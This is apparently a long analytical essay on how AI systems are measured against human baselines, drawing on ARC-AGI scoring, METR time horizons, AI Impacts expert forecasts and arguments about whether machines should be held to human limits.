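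| 100% | Puzzles that at least two people solved |
| 75% | Successful attempts, grouped by puzzle |
| 66% | Successful attempts at individual test grids |
| 60% | Average human performance, according to ARC Prize's website |
| 53% or less | The post's estimate for the 120 puzzles used to rank models |

The post's author could not tell which puzzles the 60% covered. The post's own estimate comes from a chart showing that, on average, about 4.8 of the nine or ten people who tried each of the 120 puzzles solved it. The author knew of nobody who had solved all 120.

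A single model's score is more comparable with the average person's than with the panel's. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 roughly matched the average person when it scored 52.9%. Google's Gemini Deep Think later scored 85%, far above the average person's score but still 15 points below the "human" score on the leaderboard.

The average probably understates what people can do. As in the ARC-AGI-3 study, participants earned $5 per solution and had limited time, so it made sense to skip hard puzzles. But Chollet and colleagues counted any look at a puzzle longer than five seconds as an attempt.

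The panel's 100% is also misleading when compared with the 98% human score on the older ARC-AGI-1, which comes from one person who attempted all 100 private puzzles. The comparison makes the newer test look slightly easier for people, although its designers made it harder.

### What a human baseline should report

A 2025 review by Wei and colleagues found such problems to be widespread in human baselines in AI research. *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) cites the review for three of them: samples that were small or made up of whoever was easy to recruit, people and models answering different questions, and results with no measure of uncertainty. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) cites it for a fourth, claims that a model is "above human average" made without stating how expert the people were.

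McCaslin and colleagues propose a reporting standard for tests of AI models' dangerous chemical and biological abilities. Developers who compare a model with people would have to describe who the people were, how they were recruited, how well they did and how their test differed from the model's. They would also have to explain how they got people to perform at their best. Those with no human baseline would have to say why and offer another comparison.

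Russakovsky and colleagues reported much of this information for ImageNet, including how much each annotator practiced and each one's error rate. Other people left out the second annotator when they cited the result. A reporting standard would help readers notice that a baseline comes from two people, but it would not make the sample larger.

In *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a proposal from Google DeepMind, Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) recommend testing a representative sample of adults with at least the equivalent of a high-school education, under the same conditions as the AI system. They would then report what percentage of those people the system outperforms on each of ten kinds of mental ability. This is more informative than a single pass mark because it shows whether a system is above the median person or near the top. But even a large sample may contain few or no world-class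 experts.

### A scale based on the world's population

Romero and colleagues want a scale that does not depend on which group happened to take a test. They place each question according to the share of the world's population who could answer it:

level = −log_B(share of people who would succeed)

On a difficulty scale with base 10, one person in ten could answer a level 1 question, and one in 100 could answer a level 2 question. At level 5, only one in 100,000 could, or about 80,000 people worldwide. A model that reliably answers level 2 questions but fails at level 3 outperforms most people but not the best.

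Romero and colleagues started from existing ratings of how much each question demands of different abilities. The base is the factor by which success becomes rarer with each step up a rating, and it differed between abilities. It was about 17 for attention but only about 5 for knowledge, so three steps up would mean that one person in about 4,900 succeeds for attention and one in about 130 for knowledge. For comprehension the base was close to 1, so questions with higher ratings were hardly any harder for people.

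The weakness is that nobody has given these questions to a representative sample of the world's population. Romero and colleagues instead tell a language model who took a test and how many got a question right, then ask it to estimate what share of all people would get it right. To check the method, they had models predict a whole sample's results from those of a subgroup, such as its younger members.

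On the ICAR reasoning tests, the predictions were off by 3 to 4 percentage points on average. On TIMSS, an international school test of mathematics and science, they were off by 12 to 16 points, and their correlation with the true results was about 0.5 to 0.7. The subgroups' own results had a correlation of about 0.83, so the language models' adjustments seem to have made the TIMSS estimates worse.

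Estimating results for the whole world requires more extrapolation than either check, and small errors matter more for rare abilities. An error of 3 percentage points hardly changes the level of a question that half of people can answer, but if the true share is 1% and the model estimates 4%, the level falls from 2 to 1.4. The scale defines "human level" well, but determining which models have reached it requires much better data.

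### Measuring tasks by the time people need

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task by how long skilled people take to do it. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), it used 170 tasks, mostly in software and AI research, lasting from one second to 30 hours. A task's length was the geometric mean of the times of people who completed it. Each model tried each task about eight times, and METR fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as:

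chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^b)

Here t is how long the task takes a person, and b sets how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The value h is the model's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. The formula has the same shape as Elo's, with the task in place of the opponent. For example, a model with a horizon of one hour and a b of 0.87 would complete 77% of 15-minute tasks and 23% of four-hour ones. Its horizon for 80% success would be about 12 minutes.

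A horizon of one hour refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) points out that some tasks, such as simple spatial reasoning, are quick for people but hard for AI, while others are the reverse. A one-hour horizon therefore doesn't mean that the model can do half of everything people do in an hour.

METR timed professionals who had about five years of relevant experience on average, most of whom had attended leading universities, but only 286 of their 558 attempts at the longer sets of tasks succeeded. Witkin objects in *Against the METR graph* that METR relied on a very small and biased sample of its peers. The sample for each task was certainly small, at about four attempts according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026) in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*.

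Familiarity with the work can matter as much as general skill. When METR timed people on a few of its own programming tasks, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. A task that takes a contractor 12 hours might therefore take a maintainer 40 minutes to 2.4 hours. Kwa and colleagues found that time horizons doubled about every seven months, so choosing maintainers instead of contractors could move a milestone by 16 to 29 months. The models' results matched the contractors' times better, which makes sense because the models hadn't worked on the code before either.

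The same proportional increase in the time a task takes people can add very different amounts of difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for models as tasks taking 30 minutes. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

Recent models have also become too capable for the tasks to measure reliably. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, leaving too few failures to show where its limit was. By May 2026, METR considered any estimate above 16 hours unreliable with that set of tasks.

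More long tasks would help, but timing people on them is expensive. METR (2026) increased the number of tasks lasting at least eight hours from 14 to 31, out of 228. Seven of the original 14 have no measured completion time. For these, METR counted a model as successful if it matched the average score people reached after about eight hours. Nguyen and Fithian report that 29% of all tasks use an expert's estimate of the completion time because METR had no valid measurement, for example because too few people succeeded. The share is probably higher for the longest tasks, where people have more time to go wrong and each attempt costs more.

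In November 2026, METR published a further update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), whose full title adds that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update includes more open-ended work and tasks that METR estimates would take people far longer than the earlier ones. In one open-ended task, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff judged none of them useful. Completion time doesn't show whether such work is good enough, so the human standard for it is the opinion of METR's own researchers.

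## Expert forecasts of milestones and what happened

Since 2016, AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers on when they expect AI to reach milestones defined by comparison with humans. Katja Grace has led the series, and AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists four surveys in it.

| Answers collected | Respondents | Where they had published |
|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | Two machine-learning conferences |
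| 2022 | 738 | The same two conferences |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | Six conferences and journals |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | The same six |

AI Impacts did not publish the fourth survey until September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), AI Impacts sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, some from people it had invited by mistake. Researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the six venues.

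### How the surveys arrive at a year

Respondents predict when a milestone will be "feasible", meaning that one of the best-funded labs could reach it within a year if it chose to. A forecast can therefore come true without anyone attempting the task.

Half of the respondents give the years by which they think a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. The other half give its chances by three fixed dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three answers and averages the curves:

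average chance by year t = sum of all respondents' chances by year t ÷ number of respondents

The median year is when this average reaches 50%, and it can differ from the middle respondent's answer. Suppose three people put the chance of a milestone within ten years at 80%, 60% and 10%. The average is 50%, so the survey's median is ten years, although two of the three expect it sooner.

Adamczewski (2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*) notes that fitting and averaging the curves both involve judgement. The results can differ a lot. For one Go milestone in 2016, the averaged curve gave a median of 17.6 years, while the median answer among people who gave a year directly was 8.5 years.

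### Milestones with human limits

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) describes the first survey, which included 32 specific milestones. Several of them limited how much the machine could practice, what it could perceive or what kind of body it could have.

| Milestone | Human limit | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Go players | As many games as they have played | 2034 | No known success |
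| Beat novices at half of Atari games | 20 minutes of practice | 2023 | No known success |
| Beat professional testers at all Atari games | None | 2025 | Agent57, 2020, if 57 games count as all |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players at least half the time | Sees only video of the screen | 2022 | No known success |
| Outrun the fastest people over 5 km | Two-legged body | 2028 | Disputed |

Grace and colleagues asked survey respondents when a program would beat the best Go players while "training only on as many games as the best Go players have played", and suggested that Lee Sedol had played about 50,000. They did not ask about winning without this limit, which AlphaGo had done against Lee about two months earlier. Respondents thought the limit would delay the milestone by almost 18 years. AlphaGo Zero later needed about 2.5 million games, 50 times the limit, to overtake the version that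 beat Lee.

Atari is the only game with one milestone that limits practice and another that does not. Respondents' median forecast was 6.6 years for the limited milestone and 8.8 for the unlimited one. But the unlimited milestone also required beating professionals instead of novices, and at all of the games instead of half, so the difference between the medians does not measure how much difficulty respondents thought the practice limit added. AI met the unlimited milestone first. The closest result to the limited one is probably EfficientZero's in 2021, when it beat a tester in 14 of 26 games after two hours of practice at each, six times the limit. But the tester had practised too, and a complete novice would have been easier to beat.

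AlphaStar fell short of the StarCraft milestone in two ways. In 2019 it ranked above 99.8% of players but not above the best, and it received a list of units, whereas the milestone required playing from video. The forecast of 2022 was therefore too early as a prediction of when someone would reach the milestone. Nobody can say whether it was too early as a prediction of when a well-funded lab could have reached it, because DeepMind never published an attempt to train AlphaStar from video. The forecast came from only 24 people.

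### Did the Beijing robot meet the running milestone?

The running milestone required beating the fastest human runners over 5 kilometres "through city streets using a bipedal robot body". In April 2026, a humanoid robot ran a half-marathon in Beijing faster than the human world record. If that race counts, the milestone was met about two years before the survey's median forecast.

On a strict reading, the robot's half-marathon does not count, because the question specifies 5 kilometres. People run faster over 5 kilometres than over a half-marathon, so a robot that beats them at the longer distance might still lose at the shorter one. The robot also beat a world record, while the question describes a race. This difference seems minor, since a world record is usually harder to beat than the runners in a particular race.

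The case for counting it rests on the word "feasible". The robot would have to run somewhat faster, but for less than a quarter of the distance, so its motors would have less time to overheat. Its makers would also have up to a year to improve it. Success looks likely on those terms, but this is an engineering guess, not a result.

The question also mentions the robot's body but not who controls it, so a robot steered by a person would satisfy the wording.

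The milestone was probably feasible by April 2026, but nobody had met it exactly as stated. The size of the forecasting error depends on the method. The averaged curve put the milestone in 2028, while the median answer from people who gave a year directly was ten years, or mid-2026, which was almost exactly right.

### Scoring the 2016 forecasts

Levermore (2023) checked all 32 milestones in February 2023 and judged that AI systems had publicly met ten of them, with 90% confidence that the true number was between 7 and 15. The experts had expected about nine. A milestone counted as "feasible" if a lab could meet it within a year, so he used the experts' forecasts for five and a half years after the survey instead of six and a half.

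He scored the forecasts with the Brier score, which is lower for better forecasts:

Brier score = average of (forecast probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the milestone happened and 0 if not. Levermore also calculated how the experts would have done if they had expected everything later or sooner, or if someone had shuffled their forecasts among the milestones. The last row below adds a comparison that spreads the nine expected successes evenly over the 32 milestones.

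| Forecasts | Brier score |
|---|---|
| The experts' forecasts | 0.21 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times further away | 0.27 |
| Every milestone 1.5 times closer | 0.29 |
| The experts' forecasts, shuffled | 0.31 |
| 50% for every milestone | 0.25 |
| 28% for every milestone | 0.22 |

Levermore concluded that the experts had been fairly accurate, and they were close on the total. He also took the poor score of the shuffled forecasts as slight evidence that the experts knew which areas would advance fastest. But he shuffled the forecasts only once, and the last row suggests otherwise, since someone who knew only the expected total would have scored almost as well.

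Levermore rounded the experts' probabilities down, which was rather hard on them. If they gave a milestone a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within ten, he counted it as 10% at five and a half years. By this rule, they gave seven milestones a 50% chance, and three of these had happened. The other four were StarCraft, the video game Angry Birds, Atari after 20 minutes of practice, and folding laundry. Six milestones with a 10% chance had also happened, including transcribing speech, writing Python code and answering open-ended questions. Levermore noted that progress was faster than expected in text and code and slower in games and robotics. This may partly reflect what companies chose to work on.

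The score is also sensitive to individual verdicts. Levermore recorded the unlimited Atari milestone as not met, although Agent57 had arguably met it in 2020. Counting it as met would worsen the experts' score from 0.21 to about 0.24, close to what they would have scored by giving every milestone a 50% chance. Levermore acknowledged that his verdicts were somewhat subjective. Another version of his post, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, gives the experts a score of 0.19.

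### Mathematics ahead of schedule

In 2016, the experts expected AI to take until about 2050 to match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, and until about 2059 to routinely prove new theorems good enough for top journals. By 2023, respondents expected publishable theorems around 2045. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked about long-standing unsolved problems such as the Millennium Prize problems, seven famous questions that each carry a million-dollar prize. The median forecast was 27 years, or about 2050.

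The December 2024 survey moved that last date back to about 2054, according to Todd's *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026). Less than two years later, OpenAI claimed that one of its models had solved a Millennium Prize problem. Mathematicians have not yet validated the proof, and doing so could take years. If it holds, the forecast was about 28 years too late. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2025 survey in which a quarter of experts gave AI an 81% chance of solving such a problem by 2040, and another quarter gave it 30%.

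Forecasts about software also underestimated the pace of progress. In spring 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reported that the median expert expected the longest time horizon of any model, at 80% success, to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, estimated 3.5 hours. Todd dates the first three-hour result to April, while the institute was still collecting answers.

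Todd concludes that nearly everyone except the heads of AI companies underestimated recent progress. His examples support this for mathematics and software, but checking forecasts early also favours that conclusion. A forecast of three hours by December can be shown to be too slow as soon as a model passes three hours, but it can't be shown to be too fast until December ends. Likewise, a forecast for 2054 can so far only be shown to be too late.

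### High-level machine intelligence

The surveys' best-known question is about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which is achieved when unaided machines can do every task "better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents ignore tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury. The definition does not limit hardware, data or practice, but it does require machines to be cheaper, which none of the contests did. GPT-6 Astra's result on ARC-AGI-3 would not meet that requirement, because the model cost far more than the people did.

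An earlier survey asked when machines would be able to carry out most professions as well as a typical person. HLMI is more demanding, so people should expect it to arrive later.

Grace and her colleagues asked other respondents about full automation of labour, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people.

| Survey | Median year for HLMI | Median year for full automation | Gap |
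|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

The two-generation gap between the forecasts for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and full automation is very hard to justify. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is difficult to think of an occupation they could not do, so full automation should be feasible at about the same time as HLMI.

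Grace and colleagues do not know the cause, but suggest several possibilities. Only the HLMI question included the assumption that science continues without major disruption. Some respondents may have taken "automation" to mean that employers actually replace their workers, although the instructions were to consider only feasibility. Respondents also had to consider four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and name an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated, before they answered about all occupations.

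Thinking about particular jobs may well be part of the explanation, because a large gap appears even for a single occupation. In 2016, respondents who had studied in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109. For those who had studied in North America, the figures were 74 and 124. People asked about their own job can easily think of parts that would be hard to automate, but they may not think of those parts when asked about "every task". When respondents in 2023 named occupations that would be among the last to be automated, they chose jobs in computing and mathematics most often.

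The way a question is asked can shift the forecast date for HLMI by more than a decade. In 2023, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities put HLMI 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years put it 34 years away. Nobody knows which way of asking produces better forecasts, so AI Impacts gives them equal weight. A date such as 2042 is therefore a poor guide to when HLMI will arrive.

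Changes between surveys are more informative, because the questions stayed nearly the same. The forecast date for HLMI hardly moved between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in a single year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. Expanding the survey from two venues to six does not seem to explain the change. But forecasts for the 32 specific milestones moved only one year earlier on average over the same period, and 11 of them moved later. Respondents seem to have become much more optimistic about AI in general without changing their minds much about when it would reach specific milestones.

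The 2042 estimate is also older than its publication date. Researchers gave it in December 2024, seven months before AI systems first reached gold-level scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

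## Should machines be held to human limits?

A task can have two dates, one for a machine's first success by any means and one for a comparable success under a human limit. The table pairs these dates for the contests and tests above. "Not found" means that none of those contests or tests provides a date, though someone may have met the limit elsewhere.

| Result | By any means | Human limit | Under that limit | Gap |
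|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beating the world chess champion | 1997 | Positions examined per move | Not found | – |
| Beating a top Go professional | 2016 | Number of practice games | Not found | – |
| Roughly matching the tester's median on 26 Atari games | 2015 | Two hours of play per game | 2021 | 6 years |
| Beating the tester at all 57 Atari games | 2020 | Two hours of play per game | Not found | – |
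| Playing StarCraft II at Grandmaster level | December 2018 | Camera view and capped speed | October 2019 | 10 months |
| Beating the Dota 2 world champions | April 2019 | Seeing only the screen | Not found | – |
| Scoring at least 28 on the Olympiad problems | July 2024 | The contest's time limit | July 2025 | 1 year |
| Beating a table tennis professional | December 2025 | Human reaction time | Not found | – |
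| Nearly full marks on ARC-AGI-3 | September 2026 | The median person's number of actions | September 2026 | None |

In the StarCraft row, AlphaStar's 5–0 wins over two professionals count as Grandmaster-level play, although that version played only one race on one map. None of the rows applies every human limit to the machine. EfficientZero, for example, had no limit on computing power.

A gap shows that the first result was poor evidence for the second. DQN's scores in 2015 did not show that programs could learn games as quickly as people, which took another six years. But a gap does not measure how much harder the limit made the task, because it also depends on when researchers took an interest. Researchers did not introduce the two-hour Atari test until 2019, four years into the six-year gap, whereas DeepMind began restricting AlphaStar's view within weeks of its first wins. A lab might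 also have reached either result sooner if it had tried, so the gap can be too long or too short. ARC-AGI-3 has no gap because its scoring counted actions from the start.

Canaan and colleagues observe that once a program wins, researchers usually then make it less dependent on human expertise, long practice and fast reactions. The dated rows fit this pattern. The undated rows may mean only that nobody has tried. Sony AI, for example, has not reported training Ace with a human reaction time.

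Researchers disagree about whether the later dates matter more than the earlier ones.

### Skill that developers can buy

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, the paper that introduced the first ARC puzzles, argued for controlling how much knowledge and practice a machine brings to a test. His argument has four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to acquire new skills efficiently, including at tasks nobody prepared the system for.
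2. Developers can raise a program's skill at a known task by building in knowledge or by adding practice.
3. Neither has to make the program any better at handling something new.
4. So a machine's skill at a known task is not evidence of intelligence unless the comparison controls for knowledge and practice.

To support the third step, he imagines a program that is little more than a table of situations, each stored with a good action. In a new situation, the program looks up the most similar one and takes the action stored with it. With enough stored situations it could play any video game well, but it would be no better prepared for the next game. Inferring intelligence from skill is much safer with people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it using abilities that would also have been useful for other things.

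Chollet's formula for a system's performance on one task is roughly:

score = skill × generalisation difficulty ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

The full measure averages this over many tasks, with more weight on the ones people value. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, is based on the shortest program that performs well enough in the real task. It is the share of that program that someone would still have to write if they already had the learner's starting program and the shortest program that handles all the practice situations. Prior knowledge is the share of the solution that the learner starts with. Experience is the sum of the useful new information available to the learner at each step, so a slow learner that needs the same lesson many times has more experience counted against it.

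Suppose two programs both reach a skill of 0.8 at a task with a difficulty of 0.5, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.1. The first needs experience of 0.3, so its efficiency score is 0.8 × 0.5 ÷ (0.1 + 0.3) = 1. The second needs experience of 3.9, so its score is 0.1. A contest between them would end in a tie, even though the first is ten times as efficient.

Nobody can apply the formula exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a task. Tests such as ARC-AGI-3 count actions instead. The formula also leaves out computing power, so a program can score well by computing for a very long time on very little experience.

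The argument starts by defining intelligence as efficient learning, and not everyone accepts that definition. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) grants that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that tests built on the definition may measure only aptitude for one class of puzzle. ARC Prize partly conceded this when it declined to call GPT-6 Astra AGI. However, the argument can still work if efficient learning is only part of intelligence, because a champion that needed millions of games has not shown that part.

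Chollet also claimed that researchers learn nothing about achieving generality from systems built with unlimited data, which looks too strong. In 2019 he could write that AlphaGo and AlphaZero had found no use outside board games. But researchers later built on AlphaZero's methods to create AlphaProof, for mathematics, and EfficientZero, for Atari games, so the methods generalised even though the programs did not. In Chollet's defence, Ye and colleagues designed EfficientZero to do well on a test that limited practice, the kind of test he recommends.

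### Allowing for what gets in the way

Firestone wants testers to consider limits for another reason. People and machines differ in their senses, memory and speed, and in the answers they are allowed to give, so a difference between their scores shows a difference in competence only after the tester has accounted for these limits.

Holding people and machines to the same limits can mean restricting people instead of machines. Image-recognition programs have confidently labelled meaningless patterns as crossword puzzles or armadillos, but they had to pick from a fixed list of labels, whereas a person could describe grey bars on a swirling background. When Firestone and a colleague made people choose from a few of the same labels, the people agreed with the programs more often than chance would predict. The strange labels therefore may not show that the programs see nothing like people do.

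In other cases, a fair test gives people and programs different material. People can recognise an object from a small piece of a photograph, but their accuracy drops sharply once the piece shrinks past a certain size. Programs' accuracy declined gradually on the same pieces, so researchers concluded that people and programs recognise objects in fundamentally different ways. But the researchers had selected the pieces for people. When the pieces were selected for programs, their accuracy dropped just as sharply.

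A critic could reply that a machine's defenders can always blame its failure on one more unfair limit. Firestone answers that each allowance rules out one explanation, and that some failures remain after all of them. Kim, Ricci and Serre trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same. On one version of the task, people needed six examples, while the best network was still no better than chance after a million. The pictures were simple, and people and networks had the same two possible answers, so it is hard to attribute the networks' failure to a superficial cause.

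A harder problem is deciding whether something is a limit or part of the ability. Having to move the camera in StarCraft seems to get in the way of showing good strategy, but professionals also regard dividing their attention as a skill. Firestone's method cannot settle this unless the testers first decide which ability they want to measure.

Human scores also need careful interpretation. Buckner (2019), in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that critics often judge machines against an inflated idea of human competence. For example, a panel achieved the 100% human score on ARC-AGI-2, but probably no single person did.

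### The case for keeping the machine's advantages

After AlphaStar's first wins, many people complained that it controlled its units too efficiently. Haomiao Huang defended it in a 2019 blog post that Canaan and colleagues summarise. He argued that the research was meant to help with complex real-world problems, so it was good that the program had found a strategy that fully used its advantages. Canaan and colleagues concede the point for work that requires many actions or more information than a person can process.

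The argument behind this defence can be put more generally:

1. People care about a test score because of what the system will do outside the test.
2. Outside the test, the system will keep its speed and memory.
3. So a test that removes them understates what the system will do.

Burnell and colleagues similarly propose judging systems by what they accomplish, not by how. They would measure speed separately from mental abilities because it also depends on hardware and networks. Speed still matters to them, since a self-driving car has to spot a hazard in time, and a program that fixes a coding fault in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. They would also test a system with its built-in tools, as long as the people it is compared with get the same tools.

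The second premise is the weak one, because some advantages come from the test rather than the machine. OpenAI Five received game data through a direct feed, which would not be available on a city street or in a hospital ward, and EMPA's games had pauses. A system loses these advantages outside the test, so a test that allows them overstates what the system will do. The system keeps its fast calculation and large memory, so testers who want to predict its effects should allow those.

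Even a real advantage can mislead people about a system's other abilities. According to Canaan and colleagues, the AI researcher Mike Cook noticed that OpenAI's Dota 2 agents interrupted spells and combined attacks in ways that seemed impossible for people, even though the agents had a reaction time of 200 milliseconds. He warned that because the agents excelled in team fights, they could look better at the whole game than they were. Speed is still a real ability, but this is a reason to report it separately from judgement.

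### Could any match be completely fair?

Canaan and colleagues think machines should not be held to human limits. Their seven dimensions of fairness include emotions and knowledge of the wider world, which people get from their bodies and life experience. These differences remain even if a machine's cameras and reaction time match a person's. Removing every difference would require building something "essentially equivalent to a flesh and blood human". They conclude that no single game can show whether a machine has human-level intelligence.

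Changing which aids each side may use is a poor way to equalise a contest. If a program may use tables and look ahead, it seems fair to give its opponent reference books and spare boards. But an opponent allowed any external aid could use a copy of the program, and the same algorithm would then choose the moves for both sides. Taking aids away from the program also fails if it means banning "mere calculation", because everything a computer does is calculation and the ban would rule out every possible win.

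A comparison does not have to be completely fair to be informative. A medical trial can show that a drug works without identical patients, and Vinyals and colleagues learned something by changing only AlphaStar's speed. Canaan and colleagues agree that unequal contests still have value, and don't think researchers should wait for perfect computer vision before studying strategy in video games.

Their conclusion about single games is harder to avoid. Ying and colleagues try to avoid it by sampling from all the games people might invent and enjoy, and by comparing machines with people who have had the same experience and time. This answers the objection that any one game is too narrow, but the conditions are still unequal, since their test harness had to pause the games for the models.

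### Testing people and machines together

In *Position: AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026) argue that tests influence what developers build, and that most tests treat a problem as solved once an AI working alone beats a human baseline. As a result, they say, developers aim for systems that replace people, although systems that make people more productive would probably be better for wages and employment. They conclude that researchers should also measure how much better people do with an AI than without one.

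An AI that scores well does not necessarily work well with people. Kulveit and colleagues cite a study by Bansal and others in which choosing the most accurate AI could make a human-AI team's results worse, because people had trouble predicting when it would be wrong. In other work, people and AI together rated the quality of systematic reviews with 89–96% accuracy, better than either did alone.

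Kulveit and colleagues suggest starting with real faults in open-source software. Some participants would work alone and others with an AI, either live or by taking turns, and the AI would also work alone. Besides counting repairs and measuring time, the researchers would check whether people accepted the right suggestions and whether they were better programmers afterwards. This costs much more than an automatic test, so they would use standalone tests for quick screening, simulated people for early development, and real participants only for systems close to release.

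Tests probably have less influence than this argument assumes. Employers who can save money by replacing staff have a reason to buy replacements whatever researchers measure, and developers have a reason to sell them. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that tests still affect which abilities developers work on first. That is plausible, but they offer little direct evidence of how large the effect is.

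When a person and an AI work as a team, nobody needs to slow the AI down or restrict its memory, because the purpose of the team is to combine different strengths. But the person's limits still apply, so an AI that produces suggestions faster than anyone can check them may be a worse partner than a slower one.

### Choosing limits to suit the question

These positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different questions. Even Chollet accepts skill as the right measure when the only goal is to get the task done.

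If a test is meant to predict whether a machine will replace a worker, its limits should come from the job, such as the deadlines, the information available and the number of mistakes an employer will tolerate. There is no reason to restrict practice, since a client who needs a contract translated does not care how many contracts the translator has read. The test should use the actual work, and Burnell and colleagues say that tests of general mental abilities are no substitute. It should also include a person working with the machine, because that may be the cheapest arrangement.

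Cost belongs in this comparison. If someone has to check every result and the machine tries again after each failure, then:

cost per usable result = (cost of an attempt + cost of checking it) ÷ success rate

Suppose an attempt costs $5, a check costs $20 and half of the attempts succeed. A usable result then costs $50 on average, less than a worker who charges $60. If a check costs $40 instead, a usable result costs $90 and the worker is cheaper, even though the machine is just as able as before. This calculation assumes that the checker catches every failure and that each new attempt is as likely to succeed as the last. It also leaves out the cost of training the machine, which developers can spread over all its users.

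Testers who want to know whether a machine can defeat an adversary should leave it every advantage it would have in a real conflict, including speed, memory and the ability to run many copies. Its opponents should keep their real advantages too, above all time to study the machine and try again. Canaan and colleagues report that one team beat OpenAI Five ten times in a row during its four public days, which its overall win rate does not show. KataGo also had a flaw that was not visible in its record for years.

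Repeated attempts made the Olympiad scores hard to interpret, but they are appropriate here. An attacker with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 independent attempts. Someone relying on a machine for defence has the opposite problem, because a single failure can be enough to let an attack succeed. Cost matters only because each side has a limited budget. An attack that costs far more than a person's wages may still be worthwhile if it has to work only once.

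For a new task, the important limit is experience. Testers should restrict practice on the task, keep it secret from the developers, and ask whether the machine has trained on close imitations. They have no reason to slow the machine's reactions unless the task requires fast ones. Testers probably can't equalise prior knowledge, since they can't give a machine everything a person learns in childhood or remove it from the person, but they can choose tasks where such knowledge helps little and publish what they know about the machine's training. They should also report the amount of computation separately, alongside the score. A machine that learns a task from three examples after a week of heavy computation has learned efficiently in Chollet's sense, but it would be little use to someone who gets a new task every hour.

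Testing whether a machine thinks as people do requires the most human limits, and Firestone is the best guide here. Testers should match what each side can see, remember and answer, restrict people as well as machines, and change the materials where identical ones would favour one side. Cost is irrelevant because a person's wages are not evidence of how they reason. Equal scores are not enough to establish similar thinking, since two systems can reach the same answer in different ways. Mistakes and explanations are better evidence, as o3's unintended rules on the ConceptARC puzzles showed.
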